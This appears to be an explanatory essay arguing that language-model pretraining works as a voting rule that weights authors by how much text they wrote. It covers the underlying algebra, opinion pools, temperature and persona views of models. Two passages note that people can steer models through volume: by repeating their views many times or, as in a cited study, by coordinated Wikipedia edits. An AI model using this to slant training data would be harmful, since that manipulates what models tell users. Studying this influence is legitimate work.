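# Next-Token Prediction as an Implicit Voting Rule That Weights Authors by Text Volume

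## How a model learns from many authors, and why this has been compared to voting

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each thing that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models. In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, developers run it over an enormous collection of text by many people and adjust it to improve its predictions. No one decides in advance how much each person should count, but training gives equal weight to pieces of text of equal length. A person who wrote a thousand pages therefore has about a thousand times as much influence on the model as a person who wrote one, and a person who wrote nothing has none. This has been compared to voting, with text as the ballots and some people casting far more of them than others.

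### Tokens, the corpus and the loss

Before training starts, software cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. A common word such as "bad" is usually one token, while a rare word may take three or four. The pretraining corpus is all the text on which developers train the model in the first stage, before they adjust its behaviour with any human feedback. Researchers know in unusual detail what text was used to train Pythia, a family of research models far smaller than commercial ones. Its developers used the Pile, a public corpus of web pages, books, academic papers and computer code.

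The training task is next-token prediction. At each position in the corpus the model receives the tokens so far and divides its probability among all the tokens in its vocabulary, which for Pythia number on the order of 100,000. The training software then checks which token the author actually wrote next and computes a penalty, the loss, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If the model gave it a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it gave it 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Training consists of changing the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so as to shrink the total:

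> loss = − Σ log p(next token | tokens before it)

The sum has one term for every token that the model has to predict. Statisticians call minimizing this sum maximum likelihood, because the model with the lowest total loss is also the one that makes the observed text most probable. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) calculates that the sum for Pythia has about 300 billion terms, from 2,048 predictions in each stretch of text, 1,024 stretches in each training step and 143,000 steps.

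All of those terms have the same form and weight. In Izzo's notation, each has two labels, one for the stretch of text and one for the position within it, and neither refers to a person. The software treats the corpus as one long string and cuts it every 2,049 tokens regardless of author, so a stretch can begin halfway through one person's sentence and end in someone else's. A writer's name may appear in the text as a byline or username. The model learns to predict it like any other text and can use it as a clue to what follows, but the name doesn't change the weight of the terms around it.

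### A community of one hundred people

An invented community makes the arithmetic easy to follow. It has 100 members and one topic of conversation, whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

| Group | People | Posts in the corpus | Opinion of pineapple on pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific poster | 1 | 91 | bad |
| Occasional posters | 9 | 9 (one each) | good |
| Silent members | 90 | 0 | 54 bad, 36 good |

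Suppose a corpus consists of 100 posts that differ only in the last word. One prolific poster wrote 91 of them, all reading "pineapple on pizza is bad", and nine occasional posters wrote one each, reading "pineapple on pizza is good". A model that gives "bad" and "good" a probability of one half each has a loss of 0.693 on the last word of every post, or 69.3 in total. A model that gives "bad" 0.91 and "good" 0.09 has a total loss of 30.3, the lowest any split can achieve.

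The best split of probability among possible next tokens matches their frequencies in the corpus. Izzo calls this the empirical next-token distribution, which is the number of times each token follows a given context divided by the number of times that context occurs. If a model could represent any distribution, minimising the loss would lead it to exactly this one.

If such a model completed the sentence many times, it would write "bad" 91% of the time. How well that represents the community depends on whether one counts only the people who posted or all the members. Of the ten people who posted, only the prolific poster thinks pineapple on pizza is bad, but 55 of all 100 members do.

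### Voting in tokens

The comparison with voting comes from Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who saw early that language models would keep improving as developers made them larger. In August 2024, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him and brought up an earlier comment in which Branwen had urged people to write online. Patel asked whether he meant that each writer steers future models a little, or that a writer's values and personality would survive inside them.

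In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Branwen said that people who write are voting on the future of "the Shoggoth", a nickname for large language models taken from a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. They vote "using one of the few currencies it acknowledges: tokens it has to predict". He said that people who do not write are abdicating their role in the future, and that values that are never written down do not exist as far as the AI is concerned.

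Branwen's earlier comment does not mention voting. *The wisdom of Gwern, why should you write?* (2024), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces the comment, in which he argues that in return for a little writing, every company that trains models competes to make its models more like him and more useful to him. He wrote that he would pay to have his website in the training corpora. His later comparison to voting is also advice to writers, and is a few sentences long. He did not derive it from the training loss or discuss what happens when one person writes a thousand times more than another.

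*Small edits, large models* (2026) studies 125 edits that an advocacy group, PAW, made to Wikipedia pages related to animal welfare. The paper argues that a single document's influence should shrink roughly in proportion as the corpus grows, much as a single ballot matters less in a larger electorate. It nevertheless infers that the edits already affect how the most advanced models handle animal welfare, partly because developers give Wikipedia extra weight and partly because news coverage and advocacy reports repeat the same facts. It leaves open whether the signal fades below a meaningful level in a much larger corpus.

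### How a training objective can be an aggregation rule

Whether "voting" is more than a figure of speech depends on how broadly one defines it. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine their members' preferences, defines an aggregation rule broadly, as a function that takes inputs from many people and returns one output. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford course textbook on learning from human preferences, describes two standard forms. A social choice function takes every voter's ranking of the alternatives and picks a winner, while a social welfare function takes the same rankings and produces a ranking for the whole group.

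The same ballots can produce different winners under different voting rules. Suppose three voters rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A. Under plurality, which counts only first choices, A wins by three to two. Under the Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third, B wins with seven points to A's six. A social choice function does not have to be fair. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that a function which always returns voter 1's favourite is still a social choice function, namely a dictatorial one. Some rules return a probability for each alternative, as a language model does, rather than a single winner.

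Pretraining fits this definition because it turns the writings of many people into one set of probabilities. It fits even though no one designed it as an aggregation rule. Ordinary machine learning can also aggregate without anyone intending it. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, consider a program that predicts a yes-or-no label for each person in a population, and whose developers want as many correct predictions as possible. They rewrite that goal as a weighted average of each person's benefit, which is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Economists call such an average a social welfare function and expect somebody to choose the weights deliberately. Here, by asking only for accuracy, the developers have given everyone a weight of 1 without noticing.

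The same rewriting works on the pretraining loss, except that this loss averages over tokens. Each token therefore has a weight of 1, and a person's weight is the number of tokens they supplied.

The comparison with voting has been studied more closely for a stage of training that follows pretraining. Developers commonly ask annotators to compare pairs of answers and say which is better. They fit a reward model, a program that scores answers to predict the annotators' choices, and then train the language model towards answers with high scores. Annotators disagree, so the fitting has to turn their disagreement into a single score for each answer. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that, with unlimited comparisons and a free choice of score for every answer, the standard method ranks answers by a version of the Borda count, in which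 an answer does well if people tend to prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. The equation behind this result appears in a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

A different loss gives a different voting rule. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) constructs losses that correspond to other classical voting methods, including the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a wider review, describes loss functions as implicit aggregation rules that developers often adopt without examining the values built into them.

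### The stage that social choice researchers have mostly passed over

Nearly all of this work deals with what happens after pretraining. Halpern and colleagues define their subject as the use of human judgments to steer models after pretraining. An and Du list auctions, programs that learn to rank or to vote, and human feedback as the places where social choice occurs in machine learning. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) includes a weight for each person in its equations, but the weights apply to people's preferences over choices such as who should receive a donated kidney, not to text they wrote for other purposes.

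Bachmann and colleagues come closest to this idea. They argue that the public should have a say at every stage of development, including the choice of training data. They sketch a procedure for sorting the available data into types, asking people what share of the corpus each type should have, and combining their answers into a target mixture. People would then vote on the corpus, but the paper does not consider that the corpus may already work as a vote. It does cite earlier research that calls the people who generate data "co-designers" of AI systems and notes how little say they have.

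Two other works address parts of this idea. Izzo compares models with the frequencies in their corpus but does not consider who wrote the text. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) combines several agents' probability distributions into one, but those agents are hypothetical parts of a single network. So no paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to interpret pretraining itself as a voting rule among authors.

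*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on two families of pretrained models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. It finds that the two groups favour different values, and that the difference persists across models of very different sizes. The paper attributes such biases to the quantity of pretraining data, which exceeds the quantity of human feedback by many orders of magnitude. But because it compares whole model families, it cannot separate the effect of how much each author wrote from the other differences between Llama and Gemma.

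### Four premises

Spelled out, the comparison between pretraining and voting rests on four premises.

1. **Every token counts equally.** Each token in the corpus adds one term to the loss, with the same weight whoever wrote it. This is a claim about training code and about what developers do to a corpus before they use it.
2. **The best-fitting model is therefore an average weighted by tokens.** Its probabilities combine those of all the authors, and each author counts in proportion to the tokens they contributed. The name for this rule is volume weighting. It is a mathematical claim about a perfect fit, which a real model only approximates.
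3. **People produce very unequal amounts of text.** A small minority write most of it, and many people write little or nothing. Only counting can establish how small the minority is.
4. **Prolific writers therefore have outsized influence on what models say.** This concerns the behaviour of the finished product, after developers have filtered the corpus and trained the model further on human feedback.

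## Why each author counts in proportion to the text they wrote

Authors count in proportion to the text they wrote because training weights every token equally, as a few lines of algebra prove. The proof holds whatever the authors wrote about, but it assumes an ideal model that can learn a separate prediction for every possible context.

### Sorting the loss by author

Each token in the corpus can be labeled with its context, meaning the tokens that come before it, and its author, the person who wrote that token. Someone else may have written the context. In a discussion thread, for example, a reply follows text that others wrote, but its tokens belong to the person replying. Grouping the terms of the loss by author does not change their sum.

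Let n_a(c, y) be the number of times that author a followed context c with token y. Adding up over all possible next tokens gives n_a(c), the number of times a wrote anything in that context. Adding up over all authors as well gives n(c), the number of times the context occurs in the corpus. If q(y | c) is the probability that the model gives to token y in context c, the loss is

> loss = − Σ n_a(c, y) · log q(y | c), summed over all contexts c, authors a and tokens y

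The habits of one author in one context are themselves a probability distribution, p_a(y | c) = n_a(c, y) / n_a(c). Someone who wrote ten times in a context and chose "bad" seven times has a p_a of 0.7 for "bad". Replacing the counts with n_a(c) · p_a(y | c) gives

> loss = − Σ_c Σ_y [ Σ_a n_a(c) · p_a(y | c) ] · log q(y | c)

The model's probability can stand outside the square bracket because the model receives only the context, so it has to give the same answer whoever is about to write. Dividing the bracket by n(c) turns it into an average of the authors' distributions, which can be called m:

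> m(y | c) = Σ_a [ n_a(c) / n(c) ] · p_a(y | c)

In any one context, then, the loss is n(c) times − Σ_y m(y | c) · log q(y | c), and this last quantity splits into two parts:

> − Σ_y m · log q = − Σ_y m · log m + Σ_y m · log(m / q)

The first part does not depend on the model. It measures how unpredictable the text is even for a perfect predictor. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from m, written KL(m ‖ q), a standard measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The lowest loss therefore comes from setting q equal to m in every context:

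> q(y | c) = Σ_a [ n_a(c) / n(c) ] · p_a(y | c)

In the pizza community, the prolific poster has a weight of 0.91 in the context "pineapple on pizza is" and always continues with "bad", so they add 0.91 × 1 to the probability of "bad". Each of the nine occasional posters has a weight of 0.01 and adds nothing to it. The total is 0.91, the same as the figure from the word frequencies. The 90 silent members have n_a(c) = 0, so their opinions drop out of the sum before minimisation.

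The distribution p_a describes what a person wrote, which may not be what they think. Someone who posts opinions they do not hold, as a joke or for pay, is represented by the opinions they post. Weighting by amount of data is also common outside language modelling. In federated learning, for instance, many devices train a shared model, and each device's contribution usually counts in proportion to the data it holds.

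### Linear and logarithmic pools

Statisticians and philosophers worked on averages of this kind long before language models, mostly to combine the judgments of experts. They call a weighted arithmetic average of several people's probabilities a linear opinion pool. Its main rival multiplies the probabilities instead of adding them. Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, sets the two side by side, using two flu experts who disagree about whether the next pandemic will come in 2019. With weights w_a that add up to one, the pools are

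> linear: q(y) = Σ_a w_a · p_a(y)
>
> logarithmic: q(y) = Π_a p_a(y)^(w_a) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the second set of probabilities add up to one. The second pool gets its name because it averages the logarithms of the probabilities.

The linear and logarithmic pools can give very different answers. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022), one expert gives an event a probability of 0.1% and another gives it 50%. With equal weights, the linear pool puts the event at about 25% and the logarithmic pool at about 3%, because a near-certain forecast has much more influence on the logarithmic pool. In that pool, anyone with a positive weight can veto an outcome by giving it a probability of zero. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the linear pool to a logical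 "or", which keeps whatever any member thinks likely, and the logarithmic pool to an "and", which keeps only what all members allow.

The logarithmic pool is undefined for the pizza posts as described, because the prolific poster never writes "good", the occasional posters never write "bad", and a zero from either side rules a word out. If each side instead wrote its less favoured word 1% of the time, "good" would get 9.8% under the linear pool and 2.3% under the logarithmic pool, with "bad" getting the rest.

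Each pool is also the solution to a minimisation problem, and the problems differ only in the order of the two distributions inside the divergence:

> the linear pool minimises Σ_a w_a · KL(p_a ‖ q)
>
> the logarithmic pool minimises Σ_a w_a · KL(q ‖ p_a)

Here KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) · log(p(y) / q(y)). Papers name the two divergences differently, so it is safer to rely on the formulas. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* calls the divergence in the first line "reverse" and the one in the second "forward", while Razafindralambo and colleagues swap the two names. The mathematics is the same in both papers, and Pettigrew proves the same pairing without using either name.

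Next-token prediction minimises the first sum. In a given context c, the training loss equals n(c) times Σ_a w_a · KL(p_a ‖ q), with w_a = n_a(c) / n(c), plus a constant that does not depend on the model. Because p_a comes first in the divergence, KL(p_a ‖ q) becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that author a wrote. The best-fitting model must therefore give some probability to every continuation that anyone in the corpus chose, even when more prolific authors outweigh the one who chose it.

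Neyman and Roughgarden describe the logarithmic pool as in a certain sense the best one for log loss, which is also the loss used in pretraining. This seems to conflict with the mixture of authors being the best prediction, but their result concerns a different problem. Their experts forecast an outside event, such as tomorrow's weather, and the logarithmic pool guarantees the largest improvement over trusting a randomly chosen expert, whatever the outcome. In pretraining, the authors write the tokens that the model is trained to predict. Those tokens follow the mixture of authors by construction, so the best prediction is that mixture.

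### How the prompt changes the weights

The weight n_a(c) / n(c) is an author's share of the text in one context, which may differ greatly from their share of the corpus. Let N_a be the total number of tokens that a wrote and f_a(c) the fraction of them that a wrote in context c. Then n_a(c) = N_a · f_a(c), and

> weight of a in context c = N_a · f_a(c) / Σ_b N_b · f_b(c), with b running over all authors

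This is the author's contextual weight. It rises with how much they wrote and with how typical the context is of their writing.

Suppose the pizza community keeps posting at the same rates until the corpus holds 10,000 posts, 9,100 by the prolific poster and 900 by the nine occasional posters together. Suppose also that the words "my grandmother's recipe" come before the verdict in 1% of the prolific poster's posts (91) and in half of everyone else's (450). When a prompt contains the phrase, the prolific poster's weight is 91 out of 541, or about 17%, and the model writes "bad" 17% of the time. When a prompt lacks it, their weight is 9,009 out of 9,459, or about 95%. Averaged over all the posts, their weight is exactly 91%. In the same way, a writer with a thousand times more text than another has a thousand times the influence over the corpus as a whole, though not necessarily in any particular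 conversation.

The formula for contextual weight is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability given evidence. The prior is the author's share of the corpus, which is the probability that a randomly chosen token is theirs. The evidence is the prompt. The odds start at about 10 to 1 in favor of the prolific poster, but the phrase is 50 times more typical of the other posters, so the odds fall to about 1 to 5. The next table shows how strong the evidence has to be to offset a given lead in volume.

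| How much more typical the prompt is of the other writers | Weight of someone who wrote 10 times as much as all the others together | Weight of someone who wrote 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Equally typical | 91% | 99.9% |
| 10 times | 50% | 99% |
| 50 times | 17% | 95% |
| 1,000 times | 1% | 50% |

A prompt can fairly easily overturn a tenfold lead in text volume, because the effects of weak clues multiply. Three unrelated turns of phrase, each two and a half times more common among the writers with less text, together shift the odds toward those writers by a factor of almost 16. Overturning a thousandfold lead takes eight such clues.

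Researchers at the software company Salesforce had to correct for volume when they used their language model, CTRL, to trace text to its sources. They had trained it with a label in front of every stretch of text to show where it came from, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular section of the discussion site Reddit. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) then used the model to estimate which source a given sentence most resembled. Following Bayes' rule, they multiplied the probability of the sentence under each label by the label's prior probability. When they used each source's share of the training data as the prior, the large sources were weighted "too heavily", so they gave every source the same prior instead. The sources are websites and collections, not people, and the correction changed only the attribution, not the text the model produced. But weighting each source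 by its share of the data uses the same arithmetic as weighting authors by how much they wrote.

Their results also show that the evidence side can be sensitive to a single full stop. With equal priors, "Global warming is a lie." most closely resembled text from Reddit sections for unpopular opinions and conspiracy theories. Without the full stop, it most closely resembled text from a section where people ask for simple explanations.

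Contextual weights also explain a difference between the linear and logarithmic pools. Balsubramani (2026), in *Information from coincidences*, notes that the logarithmic pool is the only one that gives the same answer whether the experts update on new evidence before pooling or the group updates afterwards. A linear pool with fixed weights lacks this property, but it gains it if each expert's weight is also multiplied by the probability that expert gave to the evidence. An author's weight changes in this way as a prompt grows longer.

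### Do models average their authors or imitate them?

The strongest objection to this argument is that language models do not write like an average of their authors. A model continues a physics lecture like a physicist and a conspiracy theorist's post like a conspiracy theorist. On this view, a model imitates whichever author the prompt suggests, so how much each author wrote should matter little.

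Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, uses a toy encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author, who writes only what they believe. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small neural network on them without author labels. The encyclopedia as a whole contains contradictions, but most of the articles the network wrote did not. Of these articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. A simple statistical test on the network's internal state partway through an article identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for A-type articles,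 the network produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

He also gives a hypothetical example in which a model happens to have written "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is". To continue well, the model has to predict what else someone who believes this would believe, even though hardly anyone in the corpus does.

The "simulators" view, which the pseudonymous writer janus set out in 2022, similarly describes a pretrained model as a machine for simulating characters, each of which lasts only as long as the text calls for it. The reasoning is that a person's traits, values and style carry over from one document to the next, so working out who is speaking makes the rest of their text easier to predict, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, add a second stage in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), where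 the training after pretraining selects and refines one of the many simulated characters, the helpful assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the two views differ over the assistant, which is one passing role among many in the simulators view but has a privileged place in the persona selection model.

There is evidence for such characters inside real models. Persona vectors are directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to character traits, and strengthening one makes its trait more pronounced in the model's text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found them in the research model OLMo-3 after only 0.22% of its pretraining, and these early vectors could still steer the finished chat model. The study covered four traits. It shows that networks learn very early to distinguish kinds of speaker,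 but it doesn't show that they distinguish individual authors.

The objection is right about how models write, but it does not contradict the derivation. An ideal model that follows the linear pool at every token also keeps its authors apart over the length of a text. Suppose the model starts with weights w_a and writes a first token y₁. The contextual weight of each author then becomes w_a · p_a(y₁) / q(y₁), since authors who would have written y₁ gain and the others lose. Multiplying the probability of the first token by that of the second, q(y₁) cancels, and the same happens at each later step. What remains is

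> q(whole text) = Σ_a w_a · p_a(whole text)

Suppose the prolific poster always continues "bad" with "and soggy", and the others always continue "good" with "and sweet". If the ideal model samples tokens with exactly the probabilities it assigns, it writes "bad and soggy" 91% of the time and "good and sweet" 9% of the time, and never writes "bad and sweet". Each completion imitates one kind of author, chosen in proportion to that kind's weight, so the average shows only across many completions.

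Andreas's results fit this. His authors wrote equal shares of the encyclopedia, and the network produced their types in roughly equal shares when it wrote freely. He did not vary the shares, but by the same arithmetic, if A-type authors wrote 91% of the articles, the network should write about 91% A-type articles when nothing in the prompt favors a particular type.

Volume sets the prior, and the prompt updates it. The rest of the objection depends on how much a typical prompt reveals about who should be speaking, which is an empirical question. Often it reveals little. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe the pretrained model as a mixture of the same form, over speakers in particular states of mind, and note that a stretch of dialogue usually constrains the speaker only weakly. Even a list of demographic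 traits fits many different people, so they recommend a long life story to hold a model to something like one person. A user who types "Does pineapple belong on pizza?" supplies no such detail, so the answer depends almost entirely on the prior, and therefore on who has written most in reply to similar questions.

Kang and colleagues also checked how closely real models approach the mixture. They compared pretrained models of roughly 7 to 24 billion parameters with versions of the same models that had been further trained as assistants. The pretrained models assigned about the same probability to human replies as to their own, as expected if both came from the same distribution. The assistants assigned far higher probability to their own replies. This supports the claim that pretraining brings a model close to its corpus. To also treat the model as representing how people in general talk,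 the paper has to assume that the corpus represents them, and that assumption fails when some people write much more than others. In *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2025) similarly argue from linguistics that a language model captures whatever variety of language its corpus represents, however poor a sample the corpus is.

Volume weighting also applies to models that sort their authors into types. If a network learns a character such as "person who hates fruit on pizza", the character's weight is the total text of everyone who fits it, and the character itself is skewed towards the members who wrote most. If one of a thousand such people wrote half of the group's text, that person supplies half of the character's phrases and arguments.

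Kang and colleagues argue that post-training makes the speaker's personality largely independent of the prompt, so that clues in the prompt no longer shift the weights as they do in a pretrained model. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes the resulting assistant as a character assembled from fragments of many speakers, which inherits its values from them. If so, how much each person wrote could still affect the assistant through the supply of fragments, but the formula for the linear pool no longer gives the size of that effect.

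### What changes when the model is finite

The derivation treats the model's prediction in each context as independent of its predictions in the others. Taken literally, this gives an absurd result for long contexts, because almost every fifty-word passage occurs only once in the corpus. The passage's author then has a weight of 100%, and the best prediction is whatever they wrote next. For a prompt that never occurs in the corpus, n(c) is zero and the formula is undefined. Useful models have to carry over what they learned from similar contexts, which is why Andreas calls a language model a "smoothed version" of the distribution of text.

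The simplest smoothing treats a group of contexts alike. The same algebra applies, with counts taken over the group, so an author's weight becomes their share of all the text in the group. The result is still a linear pool, but a coarser one. A model that treated contexts with and without the phrase "my grandmother's recipe" alike would give "bad" 91% in both, and the occasional posters would lose the advantage the phrase gave them.

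Training does push against such lumping. In the corpus of 10,000 posts, a model that ignores the phrase has an average loss of 0.30 on the verdict, and one that uses it has 0.21, a saving of about 970 over the whole corpus. In general, the extra loss from a wrong prediction in context c is

> extra loss = n(c) · KL(m(· | c) ‖ q(· | c))

Text volume also matters through the factor n(c). A finite model cannot learn every distinction, and it reduces the loss most by learning those that affect the most tokens. If two distinctions are equally sharp but one applies to a thousand times more posts, learning that one reduces the loss a thousand times as much. Distinguishing people who wrote little, in contexts where few others write, reduces the loss only slightly, so a limited model is more likely to blend them into a larger group and base its predictions for them on that group's prolific members.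 This tendency should weaken as models grow and have more room for rare distinctions.

Shared parameters can also extend an author's influence to subjects the author never wrote about. In the ideal model, someone who wrote a million tokens about pizza and none about olives has no weight in a discussion of olives. In a real network, the same parameters serve both subjects, and fitting the pizza posts may change what the model writes about olives. If so, the contextual weights understate the influence of prolific authors.

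The network's structure also matters, because its last step adds up a score for each possible next token and exponentiates the scores to get probabilities. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* points out that this is logarithmic pooling. So if different parts of a network carry the predictions of different kinds of author, their contributions multiply, although the loss rewards a result that looks like a sum. A large enough network can still produce the linear pool by computing the right scores before the last step. A smaller one may end up somewhere between the linear and logarithmic pools.

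It is hard to tell from the usual checks how far actual models fall short. Neyman and Roughgarden cite research finding that large networks trained on log loss are well calibrated, meaning that events to which they give 10% happen about 10% of the time. But a model that gives "bad" 91% whatever the prompt is perfectly calibrated on the pizza corpus, since 91% of the posts end that way. Calibration shows that a model has the overall proportions right, but a calibrated model can still ignore every clue about who is speaking.

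*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tests the separation more directly, using source labels. The researchers object that ordinary training treats all documents as equivalent, so that a meme about Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, counts the same as his biography. They trained one model of 1.6 billion parameters in the usual way, and another with each document's web domain in front of it for the first 90% of training and plain documents for the rest. They tested both on ten sets of questions, with and without a suitable invented web address at the start of the prompt. Adding the address barely changed the ordinary model's average score, from 55.7 to 55.8, while the score of the model trained with domains rose from 56.7 to 57.2.

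The differences are small, and the ordinary model had little chance to learn what an address at the top of a document implies. In another test, putting Wikipedia's address first still made the text of both models less toxic, though the effect was larger in the model trained with domains. Scrambled addresses worked too, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the labels helped mainly by showing which documents belong together. A model trained without such labels has to work out the grouping from the text alone. When it cannot tell some authors apart, it makes one prediction for all of them, weighted by how much each wrote.

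## What kind of voting rule this is, and how it can be gamed

An ideal model that writes "bad" 91% of the time, because 91% of the posts do, follows a voting rule that theorists have studied for decades, usually called random dictatorship. Each voter writes down a favorite, an official draws one ballot at random, and the option on that ballot wins. The rule gets its name because a single voter decides for everyone, although nobody knows in advance which one. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* points out that every linear pool is equivalent to picking one member, with probability equal to that member's weight, and following that member's distribution.

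Pretraining can be read as a vote in which each token is a ballot. For the prompt "pineapple on pizza is", the last word of each of 100 posts is a ballot, and one person cast 91 of them. Social choice researchers have mostly overlooked pretraining, but at least one paper has read it this way. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot et al., 2025) describes a pretrained model in an appendix as a random dictatorship weighted by text volume.

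### Temperature

The software that runs a model usually rescales the model's probabilities before drawing from them. The setting that controls this is the temperature, T:

> q_T(y) = q(y)^(1/T) / Σ q(y′)^(1/T), with the sum over all possible next tokens y′

Sampling at temperature T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the model draws a random ballot. As T falls towards 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. In the limit, the model always gives the answer with the most tokens behind it, which is plurality voting by tokens. With two options, halving the temperature from 1 squares the odds. The pizza corpus favors "bad" by about 10 to 1, so at T = 0.5 the odds become about 100 to 1.

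| Temperature | "bad" | "good" | Equivalent voting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 24% | flatter than a random ballot |
| 1 | 91% | 9% | random ballot |
| 0.5 | 99% | 1% | between the two |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | plurality |

Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach some total, such as 0.9. These cutoffs resemble the minimum vote share that some parliaments require before a party gets any seats. With a total of 0.9, "good" would never appear, because "bad" alone reaches 0.91. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) observes that choosing a temperature effectively means using a different language model. In voting terms, whoever sets the temperature chooses how to count the votes after they have been cast.

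Setting a chatbot's temperature to 1 does not restore the random ballot, because its probabilities are much more concentrated than those a corpus would produce. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) includes a test with two answers and a target split of 70% to 30%, or odds of 2.3 to 1. Without instructions about proportions, the model favored its top answer by about 665 to 1. When the prompt asked for the split, the odds rose to about 2.5 million to 1. For one five-way split, recovering the requested proportions would take a temperature of about 56, but the provider's maximum is 2.

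Because the model commits to one token at a time, a plurality vote on each token can also produce a different answer from a plurality vote on whole answers. Suppose 40 posts end in "terrible", 35 in "quite good" and 25 in "quite bad". "Terrible" is the most common verdict, and 65 of the 100 posts are negative. At temperature 0, however, the model first chooses "quite" over "terrible", by 60 posts to 40. It then chooses "good" over "bad", by 35 to 25, so it writes "quite good" every time. At temperature 1, the three verdicts appear 40%, 35% and 25% of the time, as they do in the corpus.

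### How the rule does on the standard tests

Unanimity, one of the properties theorists use to judge voting rules, requires that when all voters want the same thing, the rule returns it. The ideal model satisfies this at every temperature, because a token that everyone wrote in some context gets a probability of 1 there. But only people who wrote count as voters. If the nine occasional posters had written nothing, the pizza corpus would have been unanimous for "bad", even though 45 of the 100 members think pineapple on pizza is good.

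A voting rule is neutral if exchanging two options on every ballot also exchanges them in the result. The random ballot is neutral, but taking the most likely token at each step is not, as the last example shows. If "terrible" and "quite good" are exchanged there, 40 posts end in "quite good" and 35 in "terrible". A neutral rule would now pick "terrible", but the model at temperature 0 still writes "quite good" because that verdict shares its first word with "quite bad".

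A voting rule is anonymous if its result doesn't depend on who cast which ballot. Volume weighting is anonymous for tokens, because the loss doesn't include author labels, but not for people. If the prolific poster and one occasional poster swapped opinions and each kept posting as often as before, the number of people on each side would stay the same, but the probability of "bad" would fall from 91% to 1%.

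The results are likewise proportional to tokens, not people. Under a random ballot, a view with 9% of the tokens appears 9% of the time, whereas plurality would exclude it. But the prolific poster, who is 1% of the community, supplies 91% of the answers, while the 90 silent members supply none.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that when a majority ranks one option first, a model should return that option rather than answer proportionally. Their example has the same pattern of rankings as the earlier comparison of plurality with the Borda count, where three of five voters put A first but B wins the Borda count. A random ballot returns A 60% of the time and B 40%, while a model fully optimized by standard training on human feedback would always return B. Their preferred rule, the maximal lottery, always returns an option that beats every other in head-to-head votes, which here is A. It spreads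 its probability over several options only when no such option exists.

They also think a finished chatbot's answers are partly a random ballot among tokens and partly a Borda count among annotators, because the training method keeps the model near its pretrained starting point while human feedback pulls it towards the answer with the highest win rate.

The random ballot is best known for being strategyproof, meaning that no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences. A ballot counts only if it is drawn, and then it decides the outcome, so each voter does best to name their real favorite. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that with three or more options, under mild conditions, random dictatorships are the only rules that are both strategyproof and unanimous. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that random dictatorships keep both properties when the choice is among ways for an AI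 system to behave. Plurality, the rule at temperature 0, is not strategyproof. Under it, a writer who thinks pineapple on pizza is "divine", a word almost nobody else uses, does better to write "good".

Gibbard's theorem assumes a fixed number of ballots, but in pretraining each author decides how many to cast. An author gains nothing by misstating their views but gains a lot by repeating their sincere views many times.

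### A different link between voting and maximum likelihood

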